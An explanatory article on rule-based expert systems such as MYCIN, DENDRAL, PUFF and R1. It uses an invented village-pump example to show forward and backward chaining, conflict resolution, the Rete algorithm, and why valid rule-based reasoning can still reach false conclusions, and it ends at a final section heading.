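# Expert systems: how if-then rules reach conclusions, and when those conclusions are true

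## What an expert system is

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying explicitly stored knowledge, mostly if-then rules, to the facts of a case. The case might be a patient with an infection, a machine that has stopped working or a household's tax return. Researchers at Stanford University developed the approach in the 1960s and 1970s, first for chemistry and then for medicine, and many companies adopted it in the 1980s.

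The best-documented example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on bacterial infections. Two of its builders, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, gathered a decade of work on it in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984). In the opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, they define an expert system as a program designed to solve complex problems at an expert's level, be understandable to people, and take in new knowledge easily. In the book's foreword, Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the name a pun because the program is expert at something people do for a living and also serves as an expert for others to consult. Newell thought the double meaning would not last, because people were already stretching the term to cover any applied program with a vague connection to AI.

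### The parts

Take a small invented case. A village draws its water with a centrifugal pump, a kind that moves water only while water already fills its casing. If air gets in, the pump has "lost its prime" and spins to no effect. Part of what the local mechanic knows about this fits into three rules:

- Rule 1: IF the motor is running AND no water leaves the outlet, THEN the pump is not delivering.
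- Rule 2: IF the pump is not delivering AND air bubbles show in the inlet pipe, THEN the pump has lost its prime.
- Rule 3: IF the pump has lost its prime, THEN stop the motor and refill the casing.

A rule is a statement with a condition (the IF part) and a conclusion or action (the THEN part). The stored rules and any standing facts about the subject make up the knowledge base. Facts about the present case go into working memory, which holds everything the program has on that case while it runs. This morning the caretaker enters three such facts: the motor is running, no water leaves the outlet, and there are bubbles in the inlet pipe.

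The inference engine is the general program that applies the rules to the facts, and it contains no knowledge about pumps. Here it infers that the pump is not delivering and that it has lost its prime, adds both facts to working memory, and reaches the advice in Rule 3. An engine can also start from a question and look for rules that would answer it, as MYCIN's mostly did. For the next breakdown, working memory starts empty and the knowledge base is unchanged.

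Real rules look much like these but use more technical vocabulary. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) gives an example from MYCIN: if the infection is primary bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 that represents how strongly evidence supports or opposes a conclusion. MYCIN had about 200 rules at that point, which took up roughly 8K of the program's some 130K. Much of the rest was the engine and three helper programs, one that explained the advice, one that answered questions about the case or the rules, and one that let a specialist add to the knowledge base.

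A knowledge engineer draws the rules out of a specialist and writes them down. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the job through PUFF, a program that interpreted lung-function tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. The engineers went through 100 selected cases with one lung physiologist, wrote down rules, ran them on further cases and showed the physiologist the results. Some of the diagnoses were wrong even though they followed logically from rules the physiologist had just approved. Repairing the gaps and inconsistencies produced a set of 55 rules that no medical textbook contained. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the expert's readings between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to match. These figures don't measure agreement with independent findings about the patients' lungs.

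Building the system took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. It went quickly because the engineers reused MYCIN's engine, replacing its rules about infectious disease with rules about lungs. The Stanford group later packaged MYCIN without its rules as EMYCIN, short for "essential MYCIN".

### Three ways to build an adviser

A programmer could give the village the same advice with no rule base at all. An ordinary program would check the motor, then the outlet, then the inlet pipe, in an order the programmer had picked, and print the advice at the end of the right branch. The mechanic's knowledge is all in there. But it sits in the code, mixed up with instructions about what the computer should do next, and only someone who reads code can find it. If the mechanic later remembers that a shut valve also stops the flow, the programmer has to work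 out where in the sequence the new test belongs. In a rule base the remark becomes a fourth rule and the engine stays as it was. (Whether the fourth rule agrees with the other three is another matter.)

Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a review first published in 1977, note that rule bases and ordinary programs have the same computational power, so with enough effort either could solve whatever the other solves. They differ in how hard a given job is. Rules suit subjects that break up into many separate situations, each with its own advice, and Davis and King's example is clinical medicine. Rules suit physics badly, because a few laws cover everything and a short calculation gives the answer. Rules are therefore a good fit for pump faults, but an ordinary program is the better tool for working out the flow through a pipe of known width.

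The other alternative is to have a program learn from examples, so that nobody has to state the knowledge. A developer collects records of past breakdowns, each labelled with the fault the mechanic found, and a learning program adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) uses the common example of a spam filter, in which people mark emails as spam or not spam and the model learns a mapping that it applies to new mail. Such a model can capture patterns that no mechanic has put into words. But it needs the records, which a village with one pump doesn't have, and it may contain no sentence that the mechanic could read and correct. Davis and colleagues wanted MYCIN not to be a "black box", and they give this as perhaps the main reason for choosing symbolic reasoning over an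 entirely statistical method.

### Where the approach came from

If-then rules are much older than computers. Buchanan and Shortliffe mention Babylonian tablets, catalogued by about 650 BC, that hold thousands of omens in this form. Some are medical, and give a set of symptoms followed by what will happen to the patient. The tablets were a knowledge base, but people had to apply the rules themselves, which is the job of the inference engine in an expert system.

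The modern form came from logic, where Emil Post proposed production systems in 1943 as a general mechanism of computation. Each rule, or "production", replaces one string of symbols with another. Allen Newell learned of the idea from Robert Floyd's work on formal languages and compilers, and saw that it could be used to model thinking. By 1972 Newell and Herbert Simon were arguing that human problem-solving is probably organized in a similar way. In models of that kind, working memory represents a person's short-term memory, so it holds about seven items and loses old ones as new ones arrive. A good model must also reproduce people's mistakes as well as their successes. Builders of expert systems kept the rules but weren't trying to model human thinking, so their systems' working memory can be any size and doesn't need to reproduce human mistakes.

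Conversations with Newell in the 1960s persuaded Edward Feigenbaum, at Stanford, to try rules in DENDRAL, a chemistry program he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had begun in 1965. Its task was to work out the structure of an unknown organic molecule from a mass spectrum, the record an instrument makes when it breaks a compound into fragments and measures them. DENDRAL worked in three stages. A planning stage looked for patterns in the data that pointed to particular groups of atoms. A generator then listed the structures compatible with those hints, using an algorithm mathematically guaranteed to miss none and repeat none. A testing stage used rules about how molecules break to predict each candidate's spectrum, and ranked the candidates by how well the predictions fitted the real data.

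By Feigenbaum's account, DENDRAL rivalled human experts at interpreting instrument data only for a small number of molecular families, the ones his chemist colleagues cared about and had supplied knowledge for. Within those families, it was usually faster and more accurate than the experts. Chemists at Stanford and elsewhere used it daily.

Feigenbaum concluded from this that a program's problem-solving power comes primarily from the specialist knowledge it holds, and only very secondarily from the generality and power of its reasoning method. Programs must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". This became the field's central principle. It went against the AI research of the previous decade, much of which had gone into general problem solvers, programs meant to work on any problem. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg had argued in 1971 that even human beings, the best general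 problem solvers known, are weak and shallow outside their specialties; a chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist.

Feigenbaum's most striking evidence concerns one difficult compound. Using only its knowledge of mass spectrometry, DENDRAL would have produced more than 1.25 million candidate structures for it. The team then added nuclear magnetic resonance data and a simple theory for interpreting them, which left only the correct structure. But because the program received new measurements as well as new knowledge, the example doesn't show how much each contributed. DENDRAL also relied on a sophisticated method for generating candidates. Newell similarly noted in the foreword that DENDRAL was built around a classical search, so he called it a precursor and MYCIN the original expert system.

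PUFF is the cleaner test because the engine stayed fixed while new knowledge turned a program for infections into one for lungs. A simple engine can therefore be enough, and the specialist competence came with the rules. Feigenbaum's case studies don't include the reverse experiment, with the same rules and a more powerful engine, so the thesis's claim that the engine matters "only very secondarily" is a judgment from experience.

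### What MYCIN was for

MYCIN began in the spring of 1972 as a much more modest idea. Stanley Cohen, the head of clinical pharmacology at Stanford's medical school, had been building a system to warn of dangerous drug interactions, with Shortliffe, then a medical student, as his research assistant. They and Buchanan thought of building a similar system to warn of badly chosen antibiotics. Buchanan and Shortliffe cite a study of 340 patients receiving antibiotics in a 500-bed community hospital, in which a panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. But to recognise a bad prescription, a program would need some expertise in choosing good ones. It would also have needed data from three separate hospital computers, and it was easier to let the physician type in the facts. The planned monitor therefore became a program that physicians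 could consult for advice on treatment.

Before settling on rules, the group considered a semantic network, a web of linked concepts, modelled on a program that answered questions about the geography of South America. They found that knowledge of infectious disease was too loosely organized to fit easily into one. Cohen and Stanton Axline, the project's infectious disease specialist, found rules easier to understand, and could follow a line of reasoning from one rule to the next and criticise it.

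In the book's preface, Buchanan and Shortliffe describe the 1974 version of MYCIN as an experiment to test the hypothesis that rules would be sufficient for the high performance, flexibility and understandability they wanted in a consultant. They report that rules were sufficient, and call this one of the best-known lessons in the history of AI. They also report a limit to this result. A later project tried to teach students with rule bases of this kind, assuming that a tutor could work from any of them, but teaching turned out to take more knowledge than advising does.

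### Borderline cases

A spreadsheet cell that shows "check the valve" whenever the pressure in another cell falls below some limit contains an if-then statement. The spreadsheet program also behaves a little like an inference engine, since it works out which formulas to recalculate. But this isn't an expert system, because it lacks a specialist's body of knowledge. If a mechanic set out a whole fault-finding routine in forty linked formulas, the spreadsheet would be a crude expert system, though a hard one to check.

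European law draws a similar line, but inconsistently. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines explain which software counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. They exclude standard spreadsheets but include early medical expert systems, because those systems draw conclusions from encoded knowledge. Yet a recital in the Act excludes software that automatically carries out operations on rules written solely by people, which seems to describe MYCIN, and the guidelines elsewhere mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" in passing. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary from February of that year, says it is unclear when such a system falls out of scope, though the legal label matters little for understanding how a program works.

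A decision tree learned from data is harder to classify because it looks so much like a rule base. Each path through the tree can be read as a rule, such as "if the flow is zero and there are bubbles, then the prime is lost." Davis and King show the reverse translation, redrawing a small set of rules as a tree. But no specialist asserted the branches of a learned tree. They record regularities in the sample the learning program received, so the tree on its own belongs with the learned models. Learned rules can still become part of an expert system. Meta-DENDRAL, a companion to DENDRAL, searched spectra of known molecules for fragmentation rules and produced them in the form DENDRAL used. Experts judged its rules excellent for one family of complex ringed molecules whose theory chemists had not fully worked out. Once a specialist has read such rules and put them in the knowledge base, a program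 that gives advice from them is an expert system.

Whether a tax calculator is an expert system depends on how it was built. A program that multiplies income by a rate and subtracts an allowance is an ordinary program, however complicated the law behind it. Direct File, the free filing service that the US tax authority ran until 2025, was built differently. Thomas, Given and Zucker (2026), in *Direct File, fact graph, and a new way of building civic technology*, describe how the team wrote the relevant tax law as a set of linked definitions and kept these separate from a portable rules engine. They call the engine a business rules engine and trace its ancestry to TAXMAN, a legal reasoning program from 1976. The knowledge in Direct File came more from statutes, regulations and court decisions than from professionals' intuition, but it was still specialist knowledge, stored explicitly, which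 the engine applied to the facts of a case.

The engine could also determine which missing facts it still needed. To qualify a parent for a certain tax credit, a child must live with the parent and must be under 19, a full-time student under 24, or disabled at any age. If the parent enters a birth date that makes the child 17, the engine still needs to find out where the child lives, but full-time study can't affect the result, so it skips the page about study. If the parent then corrects the birth date and the child is 22, the engine shows that page.

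## How if-then rules produce a conclusion

Lost prime is only one of the things that can stop the village pump. The mechanic also knows the signs of a blocked inlet and of a dead motor, and puts them into five more rules:

- P1: IF there is no flow AND the motor is running, THEN the flow path is obstructed.
- P2: IF the flow path is obstructed AND the inlet pressure is low, THEN the inlet filter is clogged.
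- P3: IF the inlet filter is clogged, THEN advise cleaning it.
- P4: IF there is no flow AND the motor is not running AND the power is on, THEN the motor has failed.
- P5: IF the motor has failed, THEN advise replacing it.

P1 doesn't account for a pump that has lost its prime, which also runs without moving any water, even when its flow path is clear. The engine has no knowledge about pumps apart from the rules, so it will apply P1 exactly as the mechanic wrote it.

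### Forward chaining

Suppose the caretaker reports that there is no flow, the motor is running and the inlet pressure is low. Forward chaining starts from these known facts and applies rules to reach new conclusions. On each cycle, the engine finds a rule whose conditions are all in working memory, adds that rule's conclusion to the memory, and begins again.

| Cycle | Rule applied | Working memory afterwards |
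|---|---|---|
| Start | none | no flow; motor running; inlet pressure low |
| 1 | P1 | no flow; motor running; inlet pressure low; flow path obstructed |
| 2 | P2 | no flow; motor running; inlet pressure low; flow path obstructed; inlet filter clogged |
| 3 | P3 | no flow; motor running; inlet pressure low; flow path obstructed; inlet filter clogged; cleaning advised |
| 4 | none | unchanged, so the engine stops |

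On the first cycle, the engine can use only P1. P2 requires an obstructed flow path, which nobody has reported, and P4 requires a motor that is not running. P1 concludes that the flow path is obstructed, which allows the engine to use P2, and P2's conclusion then allows it to use P3.

No rule in this chain refers to any other rule. As Davis and King point out, the contents of the memory alone determine which rule comes next in such a system, so it's easy to add or remove a rule.

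### Backward chaining

Backward chaining starts from a question and looks for rules and facts that would answer it. This time working memory starts empty. The question is what to advise, and two rules, P3 and P5, end in advice. The engine tries P3 first.

| Subgoal | How the engine pursues it | Question to the caretaker | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the village clean the filter? | P3: is the filter clogged? | | |
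| Is the inlet filter clogged? | P2: is the path obstructed, and is the inlet pressure low? | | |
| Is the flow path obstructed? | P1: is there no flow, and is the motor running? | | |
| Is there no flow? | no rule concludes this | Is any water leaving the outlet? | No |
| Is the motor running? | no rule concludes this | Is the motor running? | Yes |
| Is the inlet pressure low? | no rule concludes this | Is the pressure at the inlet low? | Yes |

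The second answer meets the last condition of P1, so the engine records that the flow path is obstructed and returns to P2. The third answer meets the last condition of P2. The engine then applies P3 and gives the advice to clean the filter.

An engine could stop there. If it goes on to P5, it has to establish whether the motor has failed, which leads to P4. It has already recorded that there is no flow and that the motor is running, so P4 fails on its second condition and the engine drops it without prompting the caretaker about the power. The caretaker answers three questions whether or not the engine goes on to P5.

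If the caretaker had said that the motor was not running, P1 would have failed, and the engine would have abandoned P2 and P3 without asking about the inlet pressure. It would then have worked back from P5 to P4 and asked whether the power was on. Because the engine chooses the questions, the caretaker doesn't have to know in advance which facts matter.

The engine avoided an unnecessary question on P4 partly by luck, because the condition about the motor comes before the one about the power. If the mechanic had written them in the opposite order, a simple engine would have asked about the power before finding that the rule could not apply. Davis and colleagues describe how MYCIN avoided this problem. Before pursuing a rule, its engine checked all the rule's conditions against the facts it had already established, and dropped the rule if any condition was false.

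### Why MYCIN worked backward and R1 forward

A MYCIN consultation began with the program trying to apply one rule to the patient. Shortliffe calls it the goal rule in *Details of the Consultation System*: if some organism requires therapy, and the program has also considered organisms that no culture has shown, then compile the possible treatments and choose the best. The consultation ended when the program finished trying to apply this rule.

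The rest of the reasoning came from testing the first condition, whether an organism required therapy. To test it, the engine used a rule that organisms associated with significant disease require therapy. Five more rules helped determine whether an organism was significant. Under one of them, an organism from a normally sterile site is probably significant. The program had no rule for inferring the site of a culture, so the chain ended there and the program prompted the physician for the site.

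Two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, did this by calling each other. MONITOR checked a rule's conditions in turn. When a condition depended on an unknown value, MONITOR called FINDOUT, which got the value either from the physician or from other rules. FINDOUT called MONITOR to check each of those rules.

FINDOUT also had to choose whether to ask the user or try the rules first. This choice didn't arise in the pump trace, because each item there had either a rule or a question, never both. But if the caretaker has already opened the filter housing and seen the mud, working through P2 and P1 is pointless. Shortliffe marked some items as laboratory data, such as the identity of an organism. For these the program asked first and used its rules only if the physician didn't know. For judgments that a clinician would also have to infer, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried the rules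 first.

MYCIN also kept trying rules after one had succeeded. Most of its rules carried certainty factors and gave only partial support, so the engine tried every rule relevant to a subgoal unless one settled it with certainty. This was practical because, according to Davis and colleagues, no subgoal had more than about 30 rules. The engine also broadened its subgoals. If a rule depended on whether the organism was *E. coli*, the engine tried to identify the organism rather than only check for *E. coli*. This could lead to an unnecessary question, but it kept questions about the same topic together.

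MYCIN's builders chose to work backward in large part because of how physicians would enter information. Forward chaining needs facts before it can start. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter of the 1984 book on the project, physicians would have had to type in a description of the patient. The builders didn't want to depend on the program's understanding of ordinary English or to teach physicians a special input language. A program that worked backward could ask for each fact as it needed it, and the physician could usually reply with one word.

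Another reason in the chapter comes from comparing MYCIN with DENDRAL. DENDRAL used a mass spectrum to narrow the possible molecules before its rules tested them. MYCIN had no single piece of evidence from which to generate a short list of organisms.

Physicians complained that the questions came in an odd order, because they were used to discussing a culture's site, timing and method as soon as anyone mentioned it. The builders then attached a set of standard questions to each new culture or organism, though some might be unnecessary in a particular case. They also added a few forward-running rules. Once the physician had given an organism's identity with certainty, one of these rules filled in its shape and its reaction to a standard laboratory stain, so the program wouldn't ask for them later.

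Digital Equipment Corporation used R1, also known as XCON, to configure orders for its VAX-11/780 computers. R1 took a customer's order, added any missing parts, and produced diagrams for the technician who assembled the machine. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, calls it a "recognition-driven" system. Each rule describes a situation that can arise in a half-finished layout and specifies what to do next. For example, if the current job is to distribute certain storage devices among their connections, a disk drive is waiting, and a suitable connection has room, then the rule assigns the drive to that connection.

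This design makes it fairly clear why R1 chained forward. It had all the facts about the order at the start, so it didn't need to question anyone. It also had to construct its answer, a layout for a system that typically had about 90 components. A backward-chaining engine would have needed a complete layout to propose as a goal before it could look for rules to support it.

Forward chaining could still have been impractical for R1 if the engine had often needed to undo its earlier choices. In a shorter paper from the same year, also titled *R1*, McDermott calculates that on average any of three rules could fire after a given rule, and a configuration took about 800 steps when nothing went wrong. That makes far too many paths to try them all. R1 didn't have to, because at nearly every step its rules contained enough knowledge to pick an extension to the configuration that would never have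 to be undone. The exception was the sequence of modules on one of the machine's shared connections, where R1 sometimes had to try several arrangements, though it rarely failed more than twice before finding one that worked.

*Backward vs. forward chaining*, a university lecture slide, gives a rule of thumb that fits both programs: work forward when there are very many possible solutions and nobody can list them beforehand, and backward when there are few and they are known. The engine determines the direction, though, and the same rules can often run either way, as P1 to P5 did. Davis and King give an even smaller example, a five-rule grammar for strings of ones, then zeros, then ones. An engine generates such strings if it matches the left-hand sides of the rules, and recognizes them if it matches the right-hand sides.

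### The match-select-act cycle

On the pump's facts, a forward-chaining engine never had more than one new rule to apply. R1 had several to choose from on almost every cycle, and that calls for a more careful account of what a cycle is. Forgy (1981), in *OPS5 User's Manual*, gives one for OPS5, a programming language for rule-based systems developed at Carnegie Mellon University. (R1 was then running on its predecessor, OPS4.) The engine repeats three steps:

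1. Match: find every rule whose conditions the current facts satisfy.
2. Select: choose one of them, or stop if there are none.
3. Act: carry out the chosen rule's actions, which usually change working memory.

When a system reasons about several objects, the match step has to keep track of which object each fact describes. Suppose the village installs a second pump. Pump A has no flow, and pump B's motor is running. An engine that applied P1 to these two facts would report an obstruction that doesn't exist.

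A variable prevents this. P1 becomes: IF pump x has no flow AND the motor of pump x is running, THEN the flow path of pump x is obstructed. The variable x can stand for any pump, but it must stand for the same pump throughout the rule. Forgy's example is a pattern that uses the same variable for a block's length, width and height, so it matches only cubes.

One rule can now match in several ways at once. Forgy calls each pairing of a rule with the facts that satisfy it an instantiation, and the set of all instantiations the conflict set. If both pumps run dry with their motors turning, rule P1 appears in the conflict set twice, once for each pump.

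MYCIN handled the same problem with a tree of the patient's cultures and the organisms grown from them. One of its rules concerned a streptococcus from a throat culture. MYCIN stored the site, such as the throat, with the culture, so when the engine applied the rule to a particular organism, it followed the tree to the culture that organism came from.

### Choosing among several rules

Conflict resolution is the engine's policy for the select step. Davis and King list several policies, including choosing a rule by the order in which the programmer wrote the rules, by how recent the facts it matches are, or by how specific its conditions are. These policies all sound sensible, but they can give different results on the same facts.

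Say the storeroom has one spare filter, and the mechanic writes two rules for using it:

- F1: IF the filter on pump x is clogged AND there is a spare filter in store, THEN fit the spare to pump x and remove it from the stock list.
- F2: IF pump x supplies the clinic AND the filter on pump x is clogged AND there is a spare filter in store, THEN fit the spare to pump x and remove it from the stock list.

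F2 is meant to give the clinic priority. Working memory receives four facts, in this order: (1) a spare filter is in store; (2) pump A supplies the clinic; (3) the filter on pump A is clogged; (4) the filter on pump B is clogged. F1 matches both pumps, while F2 matches only pump A.

| Policy | What the engine selects | Pump that gets the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rule order, F2 written first | F2 on pump A | A |
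| Rule order, F1 written first | F1, with a tie between the pumps | undecided |
| Most recent fact first | F1 on pump B, because fact 4 is the newest | B |
| Most specific rule first | F2 on pump A, because it has three conditions | A |

OPS5 combines recency and specificity. Its simpler strategy, which Forgy calls LEX, first discards any instantiation that has already fired. It then ranks the rest by how recent their facts are, comparing the newest fact in each, then the second newest, and so on. Only if that leaves a tie does it select the instantiation whose rule has the most tests in its conditions, and if there is still a tie, it selects one arbitrarily. Under LEX, pump B gets the filter and the clinic does not, even though the mechanic wrote a rule for exactly this case.

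The other OPS5 strategy, MEA, first compares rules by how recent the fact matching their first condition is. Programmers can use that condition to name the current task, so that the engine doesn't switch tasks just because facts about another task are newer. MEA wouldn't help the clinic here, because F2's first condition matches the oldest fact about pump A.

A safer repair is to add a condition to F1 so that it applies only when no pump that supplies the clinic has a clogged filter waiting. R1 had a similar rule, which assigned a single-port disk drive only if no two-port drive was still waiting. This forced the engine to place the two-port drives first, whatever the selection policy.

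R1 also used specificity to move from one subtask to the next. McDermott divided the work into subtasks, such as filling the main cabinet or doing the cabling, and a marker in working memory showed which one was current. Each subtask had a closing rule whose only conditions were about this marker. Every other rule for the subtask had those conditions plus others, so OPS4 selected the closing rule only when none of the other rules could fire.

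Without the ban on firing twice, the pump example would never have got past P1, because P1's conditions stay true for the whole run. Forgy reports that early systems did get stuck in loops like this. OPS5 detects a repeat by the number it gives each fact when the fact is created or modified. Programmers can still cause a loop by accident. If P1 changed the pump's existing record to read "obstructed" instead of adding a separate fact, the changed record would get a new number, P1 would match it as if for the first time, and the loop would return. To prevent this, P1 would need another condition, that no obstruction has been recorded yet.

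MYCIN tried all the rules relevant to a subgoal, so it mostly did not have to choose among them. Because this might become too slow in some cases, its builders added "meta-rules", which are rules about which rules to try. In Davis and King's example, if a patient has had a bowel tumor, rules that mention the gastrointestinal tract are more likely to be useful for identifying an organism.

### How Rete avoids repeated matching

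A forward-chaining program can spend most of its time on the match step. In *Rete*, Forgy (1982) mentions systems that spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on it. The pump rules are enough to show how that time is spent.

Between them, P1 to P5 have nine conditions. A simple engine compares every condition with every fact on every cycle. Working memory holds three facts on the first cycle, then four, then five, then six on the last cycle, when the engine finds nothing more to do. That makes 9 × (3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 162 comparisons. But only six facts ever exist, and hardly anything changes from one cycle to the next. An engine that compares each fact with the nine conditions once, when the fact arrives, and stores the result makes 9 × 6 = 54 comparisons. Two of the conditions are also the same, because P1 and P4 both begin with "no flow". Testing for that once on behalf of both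 rules brings the count down to 8 × 6 = 48. (Either engine must also check which conditions are met together, which adds very little here.)

Forgy's Rete algorithm, named after the Latin word for "net", uses both savings. It compiles the conditions of all the rules into a network before the program runs. The top of the network contains simple tests on single facts, which rules share where possible. Junctions below these tests combine the results for each rule, and each rule has one endpoint at the bottom.

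When "no flow" enters the network, it passes its test and goes to the junctions for P1 and P4, which store it. When "motor running" reaches P1's junction, the junction pairs it with "no flow" and sends the pair to P1's endpoint, which adds P1 to the conflict set. P2's junction stores "inlet pressure low". After P1 fires, the new fact "flow path obstructed" reaches P2's junction, and P2 enters the conflict set at once, without the engine searching the original three facts again. If a rule later removes a fact, the engine sends the removal down the same paths, and each junction deletes its stored copy.

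The savings are much larger when rules contain variables, because the junctions then have to check whether facts give x the same value. *The Rete Algorithm*, a chapter from the manual of the Java rule engine Jess, estimates the work of starting afresh on each cycle at roughly R × F^P, where R is the number of rules, F the number of facts and P the average number of conditions in a rule. With 100 facts and three conditions, there are a million combinations for every rule.

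Rete can't always avoid that growth. According to Forgy's analysis, the number of stored combinations grows as W^C in the worst case, where W is the number of facts and C is the number of conditions in a rule. In the best case, it doesn't grow with the number of facts. The time for one firing grows with the logarithm of the number of rules at best, and in direct proportion to the number of rules at worst. Forgy also warns against using Rete where most of the data change on every cycle, because the stored results would be out of date before they could be used.

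McDermott reports that R1's cycle time under OPS4 averaged about 150 milliseconds and hardly depended on the number of rules and facts. Over 50 test orders, McDermott recorded an average of 1,056 rule firings and 2.5 minutes of processor time per order, or roughly 150 milliseconds per cycle.

A backward-chaining engine can use a simpler index. For each item of information it might need, MYCIN kept a list of the rules that could supply it. When someone added a rule, the program added the rule's name to the right list. A search for an organism's identity therefore never checked the rules about drug doses.

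### Logical rules and production rules

The spare filter went to different pumps under different policies. The choice of policy can't change the result of P1 to P5 in this way, although they are written in the same form as F1 and F2.

P1 is a logical rule, a claim that something is so whenever certain conditions hold, and it can be true or false of real pumps. Applying it adds a conclusion to working memory and changes nothing else. P3 and P5 are also logical rules if their advice counts as a fact, "cleaning advised" or "replacement advised". F1 is a production rule, an instruction to change working memory when certain facts are in it. It makes little sense to call F1 true or false, though it may be a good or bad way to run a storeroom. When F1 fires, it removes the spare from the stock list, and any other rule whose conditions include the spare can no longer fire.

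R1 revised its own work. After filling one of the frames that hold circuit boards, it added a two-foot cable to connect the frame to the next one. If the next frame turned out to be in a different box, R1 replaced the cable with a longer one. The short cable was a provisional choice that later rules could undo, which a logical rule cannot do.

The order in which logical rules without negation are applied does not affect the final set of conclusions. A rule is without negation if none of its conditions depends on a fact being absent from working memory. P4 qualifies despite its wording, because the caretaker reports "the motor is not running" as a fact.

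The order in which an engine applies its rules can't change the facts it ends with. Suppose two engines start with the same rules and facts, apply the rules in different orders, and continue until no rule can add a new fact. Call their final memories A and B, and suppose A contains some fact that B lacks. Let f be the first such fact that the first engine added. Some rule produced f, and the facts that met its conditions were already in the first engine's memory. Those earlier facts must all be in B, because f was the first that isn't. The second engine could therefore still apply the same rule and add f, which contradicts the assumption that it had nothing to add. So B contains everything in A, and by the same argument A contains everything in B.

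For rules with variables, the argument holds if each way of filling in the variables counts as a separate rule. It assumes that both engines finish. With P1 to P5 they must, because there are only five possible conclusions and each useful step adds one. A rule that created a new object every time it fired might keep an engine running for ever.

The proof assumes that once a rule's conditions are met, they stay met. Removing facts, as F1 does, breaks this assumption, and so does negation. An example is the rule "IF no fault is on record, THEN advise calling the mechanic." Given the facts about the clogged filter, an inference engine that applies this rule first will advise calling the mechanic, but one that applies P2 first won't if a clogged filter counts as a fault.

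MYCIN's builders had this problem with default rules, which filled in a standard value when an item was still unknown. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, they had to change the engine to try these rules only after all the other relevant ones.

Small changes in the order of production rules can have large effects. Davis and King mention a family of programs that Allen Newell wrote to model how people search their short-term memory. Some differed only in the order of two rules but behaved very differently. Newell used this sensitivity to compare theories quickly. Another program, written to do addition, would not have added at all if its fifth rule had been moved ahead of the first.

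In MYCIN, the order of the rules could change the order of the questions, but Shortliffe reports that it didn't affect the advice. The specialists who supplied the rules could therefore add them as they thought of them.

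## Valid reasoning and true conclusions

Logical rules without negation lead to the same conclusions in any order, but those conclusions can still be false. Whether they are true depends on three premises of a short argument:

1. The facts entered are true.
2. Each rule used is true of this case.
3. Each step preserves truth, so it never leads from true statements to a false one.
4. So the conclusion is true.

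Before the engine's first step, working memory holds only the entered facts, which are true by premise 1. The engine then applies a rule whose conditions are in memory. The rule is true of this case by premise 2, so the new fact is true by premise 3. Everything in memory is still true, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Such a chain of steps is a valid derivation, which means that its conclusion must be true if the facts and rules it uses are true.

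Premise 2 concerns only the present case. P1 is false as a general claim about pumps because it leaves out lost prime. But when a pump's filter is full of mud, P1 is true of that pump and does no harm. The argument also needs adjusting for production rules, since an instruction such as F1 can't be true or false. For R1, premise 2 would become the claim that each rule leaves a partial layout the program can still complete correctly.

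If the reasoning is valid and the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. But we can't tell from a true conclusion whether the premises are true. For example, the caretaker might read the wrong gauge on a day when the filter happens to be clogged.

### The shut valve

One morning the caretaker again reports no flow, a running motor and low pressure at the inlet. Overnight, somebody shut a valve in the inlet pipe upstream of the filter. The engine applies P1, P2 and P3 as before and advises cleaning the filter. The caretaker opens the housing and finds the filter clean.

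| Part of the derivation | When the filter is clogged | When the valve is shut |
|---|---|---|
| Entered facts: no flow, motor running, inlet pressure low | true | true |
| P1, which concludes that the flow path is obstructed | true | true |
| P2, which concludes that the inlet filter is clogged | true | false |
| P3, which advises cleaning a clogged filter | good advice | good advice, but the filter is clean |

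P1 is true on the second morning because a shut valve obstructs the flow path. P2 is the false premise, because both its conditions hold but its conclusion doesn't. The mechanic left out the condition that the valve is open, and most practical rules have unstated exceptions like this.

The engine couldn't have caught the mistake. Its output depends only on the rules and working memory, which were identical on the two mornings, so any check it ran on them would have given the same result both times. It would need a new fact from outside. If the caretaker enters "filter clean", and the mechanic has added a rule that no filter is both clean and clogged, the engine can report a contradiction. But a misread gauge or a false P1 would produce the same contradiction.

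A person who can inspect the pump can find the error by working back through the derivation from the false conclusion. They first check the statements that the engine derived it from. If those statements are all true, the rule that connects them to the conclusion is false. If one of them is false, they repeat the check from that statement. Here "filter clogged" is false, while "flow path obstructed" and "inlet pressure low" are true, so the false rule is P2.

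Digital Equipment Corporation sorted R1's mistakes in a similar way. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) lists the company's five categories: a wrong component description in the database, incorrect configuration knowledge, incomplete configuration knowledge, an input error, and confusion by the person who reported the problem. The company made a particular person responsible for each of the first four. Wrong descriptions and input errors are failures of premise 1, incorrect or incomplete knowledge is a failure of premise 2, and no category covers a faulty engine.

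### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated rules or specification. A tester can verify P1 to P5 completely because the rules depend on four yes-or-no questions (is there flow, is the motor running, is the inlet pressure low, is the power on), so there are sixteen possible cases. The tester works out on paper what the rules imply in each case and compares this with the engine's output.

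Validation means checking that a system gives the right answers for its purpose in the world, so the tester needs real pumps to check the answers against. On the morning with the shut valve, one of the sixteen cases, the engine passes verification because the rules imply cleaning the filter, but it fails validation because that answer is wrong. PUFF's builders had the same problem when diagnoses that followed from approved rules turned out to be wrong.

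### What a proof of correctness proves

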